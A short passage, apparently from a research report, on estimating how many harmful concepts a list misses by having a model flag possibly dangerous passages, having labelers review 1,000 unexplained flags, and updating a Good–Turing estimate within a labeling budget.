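Nobody knows q in advance, but the developer can raise it before using many labels. One way is to read feature descriptions. Another is to have a model answer one broad question about every passage, such as whether it could help someone cause serious harm. This would cost about $46 for the whole pool with the cheaper decision model that Rao and Callison-Burch priced. Labelers would then read 1,000 of the flagged passages that no listed concept explains and name any danger they find. The developer could add these dangers to the list and use them to make a new Good–Turing estimate.

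Those 1,000 readings use 0.1 percent of the budget, so this first step hardly reduces the labels available for known concepts. The reduction becomes significant when a candidate needs its own search, with seeds and thousands of labels, but by then the developer has at least one real passage from which to judge the harm. The broad question will still miss any harm that the model doesn't detect. Feature discovery doesn't initially depend on the model detecting harm, which is a reason to spend a little of the budget on it even though its results are unstable.
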